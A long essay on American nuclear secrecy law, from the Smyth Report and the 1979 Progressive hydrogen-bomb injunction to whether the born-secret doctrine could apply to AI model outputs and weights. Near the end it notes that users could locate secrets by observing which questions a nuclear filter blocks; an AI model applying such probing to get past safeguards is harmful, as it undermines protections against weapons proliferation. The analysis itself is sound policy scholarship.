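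The copies of the Smyth Report that went to journalists on 11 August included a few late sentences about radioactivity, explaining that the bombs had exploded high in the air and so left little radioactive material on the ground. Wellerstein thinks they were probably added in response to a newspaper story that Hiroshima would be radioactive for seventy years. The added sentences dealt only with contaminated ground. When reports of sick survivors arrived, Groves tried hard to deny or suppress them.

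### Was it misinformation?

Elyse Graham's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (2025), an article in Princeton's alumni magazine, takes Schwartz's thesis much further. Graham describes the Smyth Report as an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. She argues that Smyth concentrated on physics, which she considers the relatively simple part, and so drew attention away from the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that made the weapon possible. She calls the result a "falsified story" that people still tell, and says that few readers, if any, noticed that the book was withholding anything.

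Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear policy, replied in the Princeton Alumni Weekly with *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*. He wrote that the information in the report was accurate and was meant to show journalists and former project workers the limits of secrecy. Other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves, and in the Soviet case spies supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

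Von Hippel's argument is more convincing. Graham does not point to a false statement in the book, and the Soviets, whom she says it was meant to hinder, translated it, printed 30,000 copies and trained their engineers with it. Stimson and Chadwick had worried that the book would help the Soviet Union, which would be strange if they had been planning to mislead it. Smyth also acknowledged that he had left things out, warning in his preface that secrecy had affected the book's "general emphasis" as well as its details.

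But a book can mislead people even if every statement in it is true, which von Hippel's letter does not address. Wellerstein, who knows the documents as well as anyone, calls the bias towards physics both incomplete and misleading. A general reader in 1945 could not tell from one sentence in a preface that most of the work had been chemistry and engineering. Graham is right about how the book affected the American public, even though the evidence does not support her account of why the government published it.

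In the years after the war, chemists, metallurgists, physicists and administrators from the project wrote a 35-volume official history that was fuller than the Smyth Report, with no restrictions on what they could include. The government classified it, and most of it stayed secret until the 1960s and 1970s.

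## The 1979 injunction against The Progressive

In August 1946 Congress replaced the Army's wartime controls with the Atomic Energy Act. The first draft would have restricted only "related technical information", not basic science. But the drafters struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying broke while Congress was still deliberating. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, the final version controlled nearly all of this information.

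The act created a legal category called Restricted Data. Since a 1954 revision, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has removed from the category.

Anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Officials can decide only whether to release Restricted Data. Quist points out that even a private citizen could originate Restricted Data and, lacking a security clearance, have no right to possess it. The act doesn't forbid anyone to work out such information, but it does forbid sharing it with people who aren't authorized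 to know it.

The Atomic Energy Act also prohibits disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The Act lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

For three decades the government hardly needed a court, because people did as it asked. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission wanted cuts in an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. *The Progressive* is the only private party that refused and had to defend itself in court, by Quist's account. (The government has been milder since. Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published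 Over Government Objections* (2015) describes a physicist's memoir in which officials wanted extensive changes, but which they did not try to stop.)

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court recognized a narrow exception for national security, such as for the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops in wartime. In 1971 the court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. It held that courts must start from a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

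The Pentagon Papers had come from government files. *The Progressive* wanted to print something that a freelance writer had put together himself.

### Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program.

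Morland (2005) later told a law school symposium how he did his research. He looked up the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias, whose drawings were quite different. He interviewed five prominent experts, but none of them both knew the secret and was helpful. On a $500 travel allowance, he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb, and learned everything about them "except what they make". A Manhattan Project veteran's chance remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings gave him the idea he was missing.

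Not all of this clearly counts as public information. The Christian Science Monitor credited Morland with "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists" as well as diligent research. Bethe, who gave evidence for the government, doubted that a foreign spy could have done the same, since no citizen of South Africa or Argentina would have been let into the factories.

In February 1979 Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent out drafts of the article for technical review. One reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and then gave the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department a copy, which arrived on 27 February, and asked it to check the article's accuracy.

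Judge Robert Warren described what followed in his findings (Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met the editors. He told them the department did not want to stop the whole article, and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so it could be published. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly got a restraining order.

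The government sued on 8 March, and Warren issued a temporary restraining order on the 9th. After a hearing on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which forbade the magazine to publish the disputed material until the case was decided. To his knowledge, no American court had ever done this to a publication. The article, which Time put at 3,350 words, was an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. (The injunction lasted until September, when the government dropped the case.)

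Sewell's offer might have got the magazine an article on secrecy in time for its next issue, but Morland recalled that Day and Erwin Knoll, the editor, told him it would make a great test case. They promised to fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court, and to defy the court if they lost. Morland wanted to challenge the constitutionality of the Atomic Energy Act, and he could hardly do that if he let the government edit his article.

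The born-secret doctrine kept parts of the case from the defendants and their witnesses. Morland and the editors chose not to seek security clearances, so their lawyers could not tell them everything about the case. Five physicists gave affidavits (written statements under oath) for the defense although they could not legally read the article, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's published selection from the affidavits. Morland learned only in September which three concepts in his article the government considered secret. Warren's opinion on the magazine's request to lift the injunction was also classified, so the defendants could not read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

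### Public facts in a new combination

As Kirkus Reviews summarizes it, the defense argued that the information was already public, so Morland could not have had "reason to believe" that printing it would help a foreign nation. The government answered that some of the article's information had never been published, and that even public facts can do new harm when combined.

Warren agreed with the government on both points. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm. He wrote that published hints suggested several possible designs, but that no public source correctly described the type the United States used. He also thought that assembling such hints took skill, because a writer has to ask the right questions and recognize which facts are relevant. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from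 a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few other readers could have done.

This is right as a general point. The Smyth Report had been useful to Soviet engineers largely because it put known and guessable facts in order. But how much a compilation reveals depends on its readers, and the readers who mattered here were foreign governments with their own physicists.

Bethe had sworn that the article's concepts were not "expressed or revealed in the public literature". Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who gave evidence for the magazine, disputed this in private letters to Bethe. He sent him a set of published articles and asked him to reconsider. Bethe replied that none of them revealed much, that a foreigner would have to be very astute to connect them, and that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*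 (Morland, 2002) made the letters public.

Kidder asked Bethe to consider a different reader, an official study group in a country that could already build an atomic bomb. Such a group would search the literature systematically, and he put the chance that it would miss these articles, or fail to understand them when read together, at nil. Three cabinet members had sworn that the secret was vital. If they were right, Kidder wrote, one could not also assume that a foreign government would search for it amateurishly.

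Bethe accepted that he and Kidder had found the source of their disagreement. In an undated note at the end of the correspondence, he told Kidder "you are right" about two of the documents. Kidder believes Bethe was conceding that the secret had been public for years. The note could also have a narrower meaning, since Kidder's last letter had made only limited points about those two documents, such as that drawings in the *Encyclopedia Americana* revealed something the government's own guide listed as secret. Even on that reading, it is hard to see how Bethe could have stood by what he had sworn in March.

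Other defense witnesses made stronger claims than Kidder. Hugh DeWitt, also at Livermore, said the article would help a foreign weapons group "only by a few days". Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, argued that a physicist who studied the encyclopedia article would quickly reach the same conclusions as Morland.

These estimates may be too low, because a solution looks easier once you have seen it. Postol and three colleagues had reviewed Morland's draft before the lawsuit. In their book *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), they admit that the draft contained a couple of concepts that had not occurred to them, but add that none of them had ever tried to work out how to make such a weapon.

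### Blind alleys and lost time

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not think it was a construction guide, writing that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" because the work takes a large industry and resourceful scientists.

He used an example from 1939 to show that capable people can miss simple things. The French physicists' equation did not fully account for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. The idea now seems elementary, but Warren wrote that no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. This is a good reply to DeWitt and Postol, because the people who missed it were some of the best in the field and were working directly on the problem.

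Warren then concluded that once a country learns the basic concepts, "the remainder of the process may easily follow." The example does not support so strong a conclusion, because turning the concepts of 1939 into a bomb took the whole Manhattan Project. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own remark about basements.

He also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test. That would be good evidence that the bomb was hard to build if many countries had tried. But DeVolpi and colleagues thought Day's reasons for publishing were not foolish, and he could have added that most small countries would gain nothing militarily from a hydrogen bomb, since atomic bombs are destructive enough. Kidder told Bethe that a country would need a series of nuclear tests, at least one of them large, and would risk sanctions or even attack.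 He thought this would affect its decision far more than anything in a magazine.

Bethe's best evidence was France, which had competent scientists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that France had taken ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, though the actual interval was eight and a half years, from 1960 to 1968. Kidder replied that the delay might have had other technical or political causes. One government affidavit gave the interval as two to nine years for the countries that already had hydrogen bombs. Working out the main idea took only part of that time, so publication might have saved a determined country from a few days to a few years.

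The article's value to such a country also depended on whether the country could trust it. DeVolpi and colleagues had found serious technical errors in the draft and none of the numbers that a designer would need. They could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. Kidder thought the drawing more likely to mislead a designer than to help one. But the government, in trying to suppress the article, stated in public affidavits that Morland had the essentials right, which no outsider could have known. As with the Smyth Report, official confirmation could help a rival more than a good guess could.

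Bethe also worried that the article might lead countries to think about hydrogen bombs that otherwise would not have. Kidder answered that the government had already done so by suing, which told the world "with much fanfare" that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had discovered the secret. Bethe agreed that the publicity was an incentive, but asked whether the government should let people publish any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that it should not if the secret was real, but that this one would probably turn out not to be real.

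Warren also argued that delay can sometimes matter a great deal, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War. The point is sound, but it makes the length of the delay the central question, and Warren did not estimate it. He wrote only that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed.

### Whether public debate needs the technical detail

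Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details about the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. The Justice Department said the same, as did Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded in 1946 to work for arms control. Knoll had written that the public needed the article to understand the case for a ban on nuclear tests. Stone did not see how ignorance of the bomb's workings hampered supporters of such a ban.

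Knoll argued that secrecy withheld what people needed to judge questions of environmental protection, workers' health, arms control and federal spending. This is a good reason to publish many things, such as what the factories released into the air, but it doesn't obviously extend to how the weapon works.

DeVolpi and colleagues offer better examples. In the 1960s and early 1970s, officials wanted to build a missile system to shoot down incoming warheads. Scientists outside the program worked out how it would perform and showed that simple countermeasures could defeat it. DeVolpi and colleagues believe the government would otherwise have built it. They also describe a dispute over the test ban in which weapons officials told Congress they had to keep testing to trust the stockpile. Nobody could check that claim without knowing something about how the weapons worked. Several of the officials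 who had opposed the ban later swore that Morland's article would gravely harm efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

These examples show that independent experts need technical knowledge and that the public benefits when they have it, but not that the knowledge has to appear in a magazine. DeVolpi and colleagues themselves observe in their reply to Stone that some of the test ban's supporters had security clearances. When these physicists first read Morland's draft, they thought that many of the details were irrelevant to his case and that he could make his points about secrecy with far less specific ones.

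In his first affidavit, Morland made an argument about secrecy rather than weapons policy. He quoted Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person will venture an opinion where he believes that somebody else knows the truth. Morland argued that if the government merely appears to have a monopoly of information, it also gets a monopoly of "responsible" opinion. He wanted to show that the most famous secret of all was not really a secret, and he could not do so without saying what it was.

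This is a real answer to Warren, because here the technical detail was the evidence. It proves a bit too much, though, since anyone who found out any secret could defend publishing it in the same way. Morland might also have shown the article to a panel of independent experts and published their verdict, which would have made the point less vividly. (It would not have made much of a magazine cover.)

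Warren also framed the question oddly. Under the heavy presumption against prior restraint, the government has to prove that the court must stop an article, so a publisher doesn't have to prove that readers need it.

Any rule that protects political argument but not technical detail needs a clear boundary between the two. Congress had given up on drawing a similar line in 1946. Wellerstein (2008) found that during the first debate over the hydrogen bomb, the government told scientists not to discuss "technical information" but also had trouble defining the boundary in practice.

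### The argument from unequal harms

Warren based most of his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, somebody could later correct the mistake, but wrongly letting it publish could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. The table shows the possible outcomes.

| | Publication would not cause a nuclear war | Publication would cause a nuclear war |
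|---|---|---|
| **The court stops the article** | The magazine loses its freedom to publish until a court corrects the mistake | The order prevents the war, if it really keeps the information from spreading |
| **The court allows the article** | The magazine publishes and no war follows | A nuclear war that nobody can undo |

Warren compared wrongly silencing a magazine with a nuclear war. The war is worse, but the comparison leaves out how likely it is. The injunction does more good than harm if q > C/W, where q is the amount by which the injunction lowers the probability of nuclear war, C is the harm of silencing the magazine, and W is the harm of the war.

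If a nuclear war is a million times as bad as silencing a magazine, q has to be more than one in a million to justify an injunction. If one treats the war as infinitely bad, any q above zero is enough. A judge could then ban physics textbooks, geological surveys of uranium and the encyclopedias Morland started from, because each surely adds something to the chance that some country builds a bomb and uses it.

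A court would have to estimate probabilities like the following invented ones. Suppose the article has a one in 100 chance of giving one more country hydrogen bombs, that this would add one in 1,000 to the chance of a nuclear war, and that an injunction has an even chance of keeping the information from that country. Then q is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/2, or five in a million, and the injunction passes the test. If the idea is already in encyclopedias, and the injunction has only a one in 20 chance of keeping it from the country, q falls to one in two million and the injunction fails, even though the war would be just as terrible. So the case depended on the disputes about what was already public and how much time the article would save, which the disparity of risk could not settle.

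The table also assumes that only publication can lead to war. Morland and Knoll thought secrecy sustained the arms race. Kidder thought the illusion of a secret gave people a false sense of security and distracted them from controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which were the real obstacle to building a bomb. If they were right, stopping the article could have made a war slightly more likely.

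Warren did not rely on this argument alone. He had already found that the article contained vital information that was not public, and he restrained only the technical parts. He also questioned whether the choice was really so stark, and concluded that only time could tell. But his wording became much more confident in the formal findings. He wrote in the opinion that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation, but in the findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". The *New York Times* had at first thought a week or two of restraint tolerable, but after the injunction it complained that Warren had given in to eminent witnesses whose judgments he felt too ignorant to dispute.

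To fit the case into the exception in *Near*, Warren compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime. The two may be alike in how much harm they can do, but an enemy who learns when a troopship sails can sink it that week. Building a hydrogen bomb with the help of Morland's article would first have required a government that wanted one, an atomic bomb to start from, and, by DeVolpi and colleagues' estimate, a program costing billions of dollars.

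Warren considered the Pentagon Papers case different because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. He called the last difference the most vital, but concluded that he could have issued the injunction even without a statute, so his decision did not depend on the born-secret doctrine.

### The offer of mediation

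Warren made one attempt to avoid issuing the injunction. Three days before the hearing, Stone's federation had filed a brief proposing that mediators go through the disputed passages with both sides. The government wanted only certain deletions, and Stone thought the magazine could probably accept most of them without losing anything it cared about. He also warned that *The Progressive* might lose in the Supreme Court and leave the whole press with a bad precedent.

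The brief also discussed recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genes from different organisms, which was then a few years old. Stone suggested that it might someday reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published" and also raise questions that the public badly needed to discuss. He wanted the court to set an example for later disputes over other technologies.

Warren was impressed, and repeated the remark about recombinant DNA in his opinion. He adjourned the hearing until two o'clock and asked both sides to consider a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, which would have had ten days. The government accepted, but the magazine declined. The Federation of American Scientists reported this to its members with regret in *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979).

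The refusal is not surprising, because the editors denied that the government had any right to cut sentences, and mediation would have been about which ones to cut. Agreeing to it would also have extended the restraining order past that day's deadline for the May issue.

The federation then made a second proposal, which did not depend on the magazine's consent. It urged the court to bring together the scientists whose affidavits conflicted and have them write down where they agreed and disagreed. Warren had already rejected a similar idea, a panel of experts to advise the court, because he thought it would only produce more opinions. But the federation argued that the existing witnesses had barely spoken to one another, and that they would do better in front of a blackboard than under cross-examination.

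Bethe and Kidder's letters, which began a week after the injunction, were a small private version of this. Within six weeks they had agreed on exactly where they disagreed, which the affidavits had not made clear. Bethe wrote in May that without the legal proceedings they might even have reached "some agreement on middle ground".

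## How the injunction ended, and whether its law reaches AI

The magazine's lawyers soon had stronger evidence than encyclopedias. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It was one of two Livermore laboratory progress reports, from 1956 and 1958, that officials had declassified by mistake. The defendants said both had been open to the public for several years. On 11 June 1979 the government agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

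On 15 June, Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He relied on an earlier decision that classified information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it, because readers trust an official who knows the facts more than a reporter who may be guessing. He held that a mistaken declassification did not count as official disclosure, and noted that the library had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

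This rule makes sense for rumors, but it fits the two reports badly. People who knew the facts had written the reports, so a foreign physicist who came across them had good reason to believe them, even if nobody had meant to release them. The earlier decision also concerned a book by a former CIA officer who, unlike Morland, had promised to keep the agency's secrets. Finally, the government has to justify a prior restraint, so doubt about whether the secret was already public should have counted against the injunction. Warren instead wrote that nobody had shown the injunction to be ineffectual.

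Warren's argument about the press was stronger. The defendants cited several articles, including two that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had printed that spring because of the case. The government dismissed these as "literature of speculation", and Warren agreed that specifying the three concepts is quite different from mentioning many ideas that may or may not matter. But by his own account, published sources had possibly revealed two of the three by March, so his argument depended heavily on the third.

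The magazine asked the federal appeals court in Chicago and the Supreme Court for a quick hearing, and both refused. Morland and the editors learned only from the court that the magazine's lawyers had waived the right to one. Three appeals judges heard the case in mid-September. By then, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government had moved away from the Pentagon Papers standard and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

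### Two letters to senators

DeVolpi and his three co-authors, all scientists at Argonne, had written in April to John Glenn, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They objected that officials had confirmed Morland's description in public affidavits, and raised the possibility that this was deliberate. After several weeks the subcommittee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it, which more or less confirmed the secret a second time.

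In June the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed the letter in defiance of a government order. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, seven newspapers published it.

Hugh DeWitt, the Livermore physicist who had given evidence for the magazine, sent a copy of the letter to Charles Hansen, not knowing it was classified. Hansen was a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources and submitted the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance; the winner would be the first person whose design the department classified.

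On 27 August Hansen sent a long letter to Senator Charles Percy. To show how much an amateur could deduce, he included a design he had pieced together without seeing Morland's article. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent people who he claimed had revealed secrets.

The department classified this letter too, and got a court order that stopped the *Daily Californian* from printing it. But Hansen had sent copies to other newspapers. The conservative *Chicago Tribune* told the government that it planned to print parts of the letter, and dared officials to try to stop publication. The *Madison Press Connection*, from *The Progressive*'s home town, was the first to print the letter, on 16 September.

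The government then dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*. The appeals court vacated the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. DeVolpi and colleagues call the six-month delay the longest prior restraint on publication in American history.

The government said it was withdrawing because Hansen's letter had let the secret out. This was odd, because by the standard it had used in June, a hobbyist's letter was speculation, and Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's. Two official reports had not been enough to end the case, perhaps because a library can take a report off its shelves but nobody can recall a newspaper. DeVolpi and colleagues thought officials were also relieved to have a reason to withdraw, because their position was becoming untenable and withdrawing left the born-secret doctrine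 undamaged.

Officials also suspected that government scientists had leaked secrets to the people who wrote the articles and letters. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry but announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone.

### How a lawsuit leaks

Officials had understood for decades that objecting to a text can give a secret away. *News and Notes* (2015), a post on Wellerstein's blog, describes their usual policy as "no comment". They sometimes appealed privately to an editor's patriotism but generally avoided threatening prosecution, because telling an outsider that he had hit on classified information effectively revealed it. They sometimes applied the policy inconsistently, saying "no comment" about one paragraph but not about another.

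A lawsuit makes that policy impossible, because to get an injunction the government had to persuade a judge that Morland's article was accurate enough to be dangerous. Before March 1979 the article was one guess among several, and a foreign reader could not know whether it was better than the encyclopedia drawings Morland had started from. A good guess can save a physicist some time, so DeVolpi and colleagues went too far in thinking that the material had essentially no value to another country without official confirmation. But confirmation is very valuable to a government deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on an idea.

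Asking for deletions reveals even more than suing over a whole article, because it shows which parts matter. If three of the ten ideas in a draft are secret, there are 120 possible sets of three, and a list of the censor's cuts identifies the right one. The government never published such a list for Morland's article. But the editors had already sent drafts to several reviewers. If the magazine had accepted the government's offer to rewrite the secret parts, anyone with an earlier draft could have compared the two versions, as the Soviet translators of the Smyth Report apparently did.

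The trial also gathered scattered information. To show that Morland's concepts were public, the defense had to say where a reader could find them. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne scientists, warned officials that some references in his unclassified affidavit might point to classified concepts in college textbooks. DeVolpi and colleagues write that officials ignored him. Warren's June opinion, once classified, is now freely available and names the three concepts.

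Mark and Scher describe a similar problem in prosecutions for leaking. The government may have to reveal more secrets in open court to prove a leak, so it often prefers to deal with leakers administratively.

Finally, a lawsuit attracts attention. Rotow searched the library at Los Alamos, and Hansen wrote to Percy, at least partly because of the case against *The Progressive*. Even a quieter dispute can have this effect. After the *New York Times* reported in 2015 on changes officials wanted to the physicist Kenneth Ford's memoir, the Federation of American Scientists found that the book ranked first on Amazon in physics, nuclear physics and military technology.

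The government did have reasons to sue. It had only days before the magazine's deadline, and if it said nothing, any foreign government could buy an article that U.S. government experts considered accurate. Confirmation is also much less useful to somebody who cannot read the text, and the injunction kept the article out of print for six months. During that time, most people knew that Morland was right but not what he had written. And if officials never enforced the law for fear of confirming a secret, the law would not protect any secret that an outsider had worked out.

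They also wanted a precedent. On 10 March James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four newspapers, partly to keep them from publishing the article themselves. One editor asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or because of the article. "Both," Schlesinger replied. "Either would be sufficient."

People who work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons still have good reasons to want secrecy. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, the text of a talk at a law school conference, said that the problem had become how to keep information about the bomb in, rather than how to get it out. It gave the example of Libya, which had bought a workable bomb design. Libya would hardly have paid for a design if it could have found one as good in a library, so reliable, detailed designs evidently remained valuable long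 after 1979. But Morland's article, which had no numbers, was much less worth protecting.

The government's bigger mistake was to confirm the article's accuracy in order to get an injunction that was only temporary. Once several outsiders could reach the same ideas, the order could protect the secret only if all of them kept quiet, which was the problem Szilard faced in 1939. Officials would probably have protected more by saying "no comment" and letting the article appear as one more amateur's guess. In fairness, they did not know in March that two of their own reports were in a public library.

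### What was left of the doctrine

*The Progressive* had risked a great deal for a test case and did not want it to end without a ruling, but it did. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, in the November issue, the editors wrote that they were "vigorously resisting" the government's attempt to have the case declared moot, meaning that there was no longer a dispute to decide. They also complained that the Justice Department wanted to keep some of the court documents secret forever.

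The law was left with a preliminary injunction from one district court. Warren had issued it before any trial, on the basis of written statements from witnesses whom nobody had cross-examined, and the appeals court vacated it without deciding whether he was right. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says that his opinion continues to provide precedent. Another judge may certainly find it persuasive, but Mark and Scher point out that no court outside his district is bound by it. (Strictly speaking, a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges in the same district either.)

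Anthony Lewis, a *New York Times* columnist, worried at the time that the case would remain "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations". Later administrations have rarely used it. In a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, and calls the policy constitutionally questionable. No appeals court has had to decide whether the policy is constitutional.

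This uncertainty has probably suited the government. It can still tell a private researcher that his work is Restricted Data, and the researcher has to decide whether to risk prison to find out if the doctrine is valid. The government would lose this advantage if it sued somebody who contested the case and an appeals court ruled against it.

### Can a model's output be born secret?

A language model can do much of what Morland did, and far faster. It has been trained on a large part of the public literature, and can pick out relevant facts and combine them. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to the result.

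Zhang and Henderson start from the born-secret doctrine. If a model writes instructions for building a bomb, the text may be Restricted Data as soon as it exists, and the company running the model may be illegally communicating it to the user. They see "a high chance" of liability even if the model drew only on public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the company to examine what its model produces.

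The 1979 ruling gives this argument only partial support, because Warren also found that some of Morland's material was not public. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry discloses nothing new by that standard, but one that correctly combines facts nobody has combined before might be in Morland's position.

Enforcement would also run into the problem officials had in 1979. Users who ask models for weapon designs will get many different answers, some of them wrong, and people without expertise cannot tell which are right. If the government sues a company over one answer, it tells everyone which answer to believe. It would do better to act against a model's general ability to produce such answers.

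The Act requires "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to do harm, and a company might answer that it had none. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren did not look closely at what Morland and his editors believed. Once he had decided that the article was dangerous, he more or less assumed they had reason to believe this. A court could treat an AI company the same way, especially if the company had itself warned about the risk. Zhang and Henderson quote an Anthropic statement from October 2024 that its models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

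It would be unfortunate if courts used such warnings against the companies that make them, because a company that tested its models carefully and published the results would then run a greater legal risk than one that never tested them. A court could avoid this by treating careful testing as evidence that the company was trying to prevent harm, but the 1979 ruling doesn't require it to.

A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells people, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. The question is harder for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. The weights themselves, or at least those that encode the information, might then be Restricted Data from the moment training put it there. The company could not take the model back after releasing it.

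It is hard to say what it means for a model's weights to contain a secret, because researchers usually cannot point to a particular set of numbers that holds a particular fact. A capable model also doesn't need to have stored a design to produce one. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson use his case to argue that the legal risk grows as models approach the ability of a physics undergraduate, which the best models have since far exceeded.

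Phillips had worked out his design. If being able to work something out counts as possessing it, then every sufficiently capable model is Restricted Data, and so are many physicists. The Act does not treat people this way, since it restricts only what they tell others. A sensible rule for open weights would probably have to depend on how easily users can get dangerous answers out of a model, whether the model memorized them or derives them. One can test this, but it is quite different from the statute's idea of "data".

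Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They think informal conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will follow. Developers need help because an engineer without a security clearance often cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapons is correct, and an official who told her would be disclosing Restricted Data.

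Some of this testing already happens. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

A filter of this kind can leak information in the same way as a censor's list of cuts. If it blocks only questions that touch on real secrets, a patient user can find out where the secrets are by seeing which questions it blocks. The designers can reduce this risk by blocking a lot of harmless material as well, but this makes the model less useful to students and reactor engineers.

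The Act may also limit what American states can do. Zhang and Henderson discuss a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 but never became law. It would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear and certain other weapons. Because federal law already controls nuclear weapons information, and the Act has no clause that preserves state laws, a court might strike down the nuclear part of such a bill.

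Zhang and Henderson end their article by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. Kidder made a similar point about plutonium and enriched uranium in 1979. This seems right for nuclear weapons, where the materials are scarce and governments already guard them, but it is less reassuring for dangers that do not require rare materials.

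### Could the government classify AI research?

The Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model that can explain a bomb, but it would not apply to a paper on how to train a better model. Congress would have to pass a new law to make such papers secret. Mark and Scher think no existing agency has the authority to do so, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize any regulation of major economic or political importance.

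They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a model for that law, which could cover new results faster than an ordinary federal rule. An ordinary rule can go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps alone can take seven or eight months, and AI research may have moved on by then. A born-secret rule would apply to a new result immediately, without an official having to notice it first. But researchers would have to judge for themselves whether a result was secret, and they could be prosecuted if they guessed wrong.

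The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher expect it to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Labeling a paper as classified does not by itself stop anyone from printing it, as the government found with the Pentagon Papers. To enforce the label, the government would need a court order, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. As in 1979, a court would have to presume the order unconstitutional unless the government showed direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

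Mark and Scher doubt that a court would find such harm from AI research without hard evidence. In 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Evidence that a technology can be destructive would not be enough to win an injunction. Nobody in 1979 disputed that hydrogen bombs were destructive. The weak part of the government's case was its claim that the harm would be immediate. That claim might be stronger against a paper on AI training methods, since a competitor with enough computers could try the method within weeks. But the government would still have to show that the resulting model would cause a disaster.

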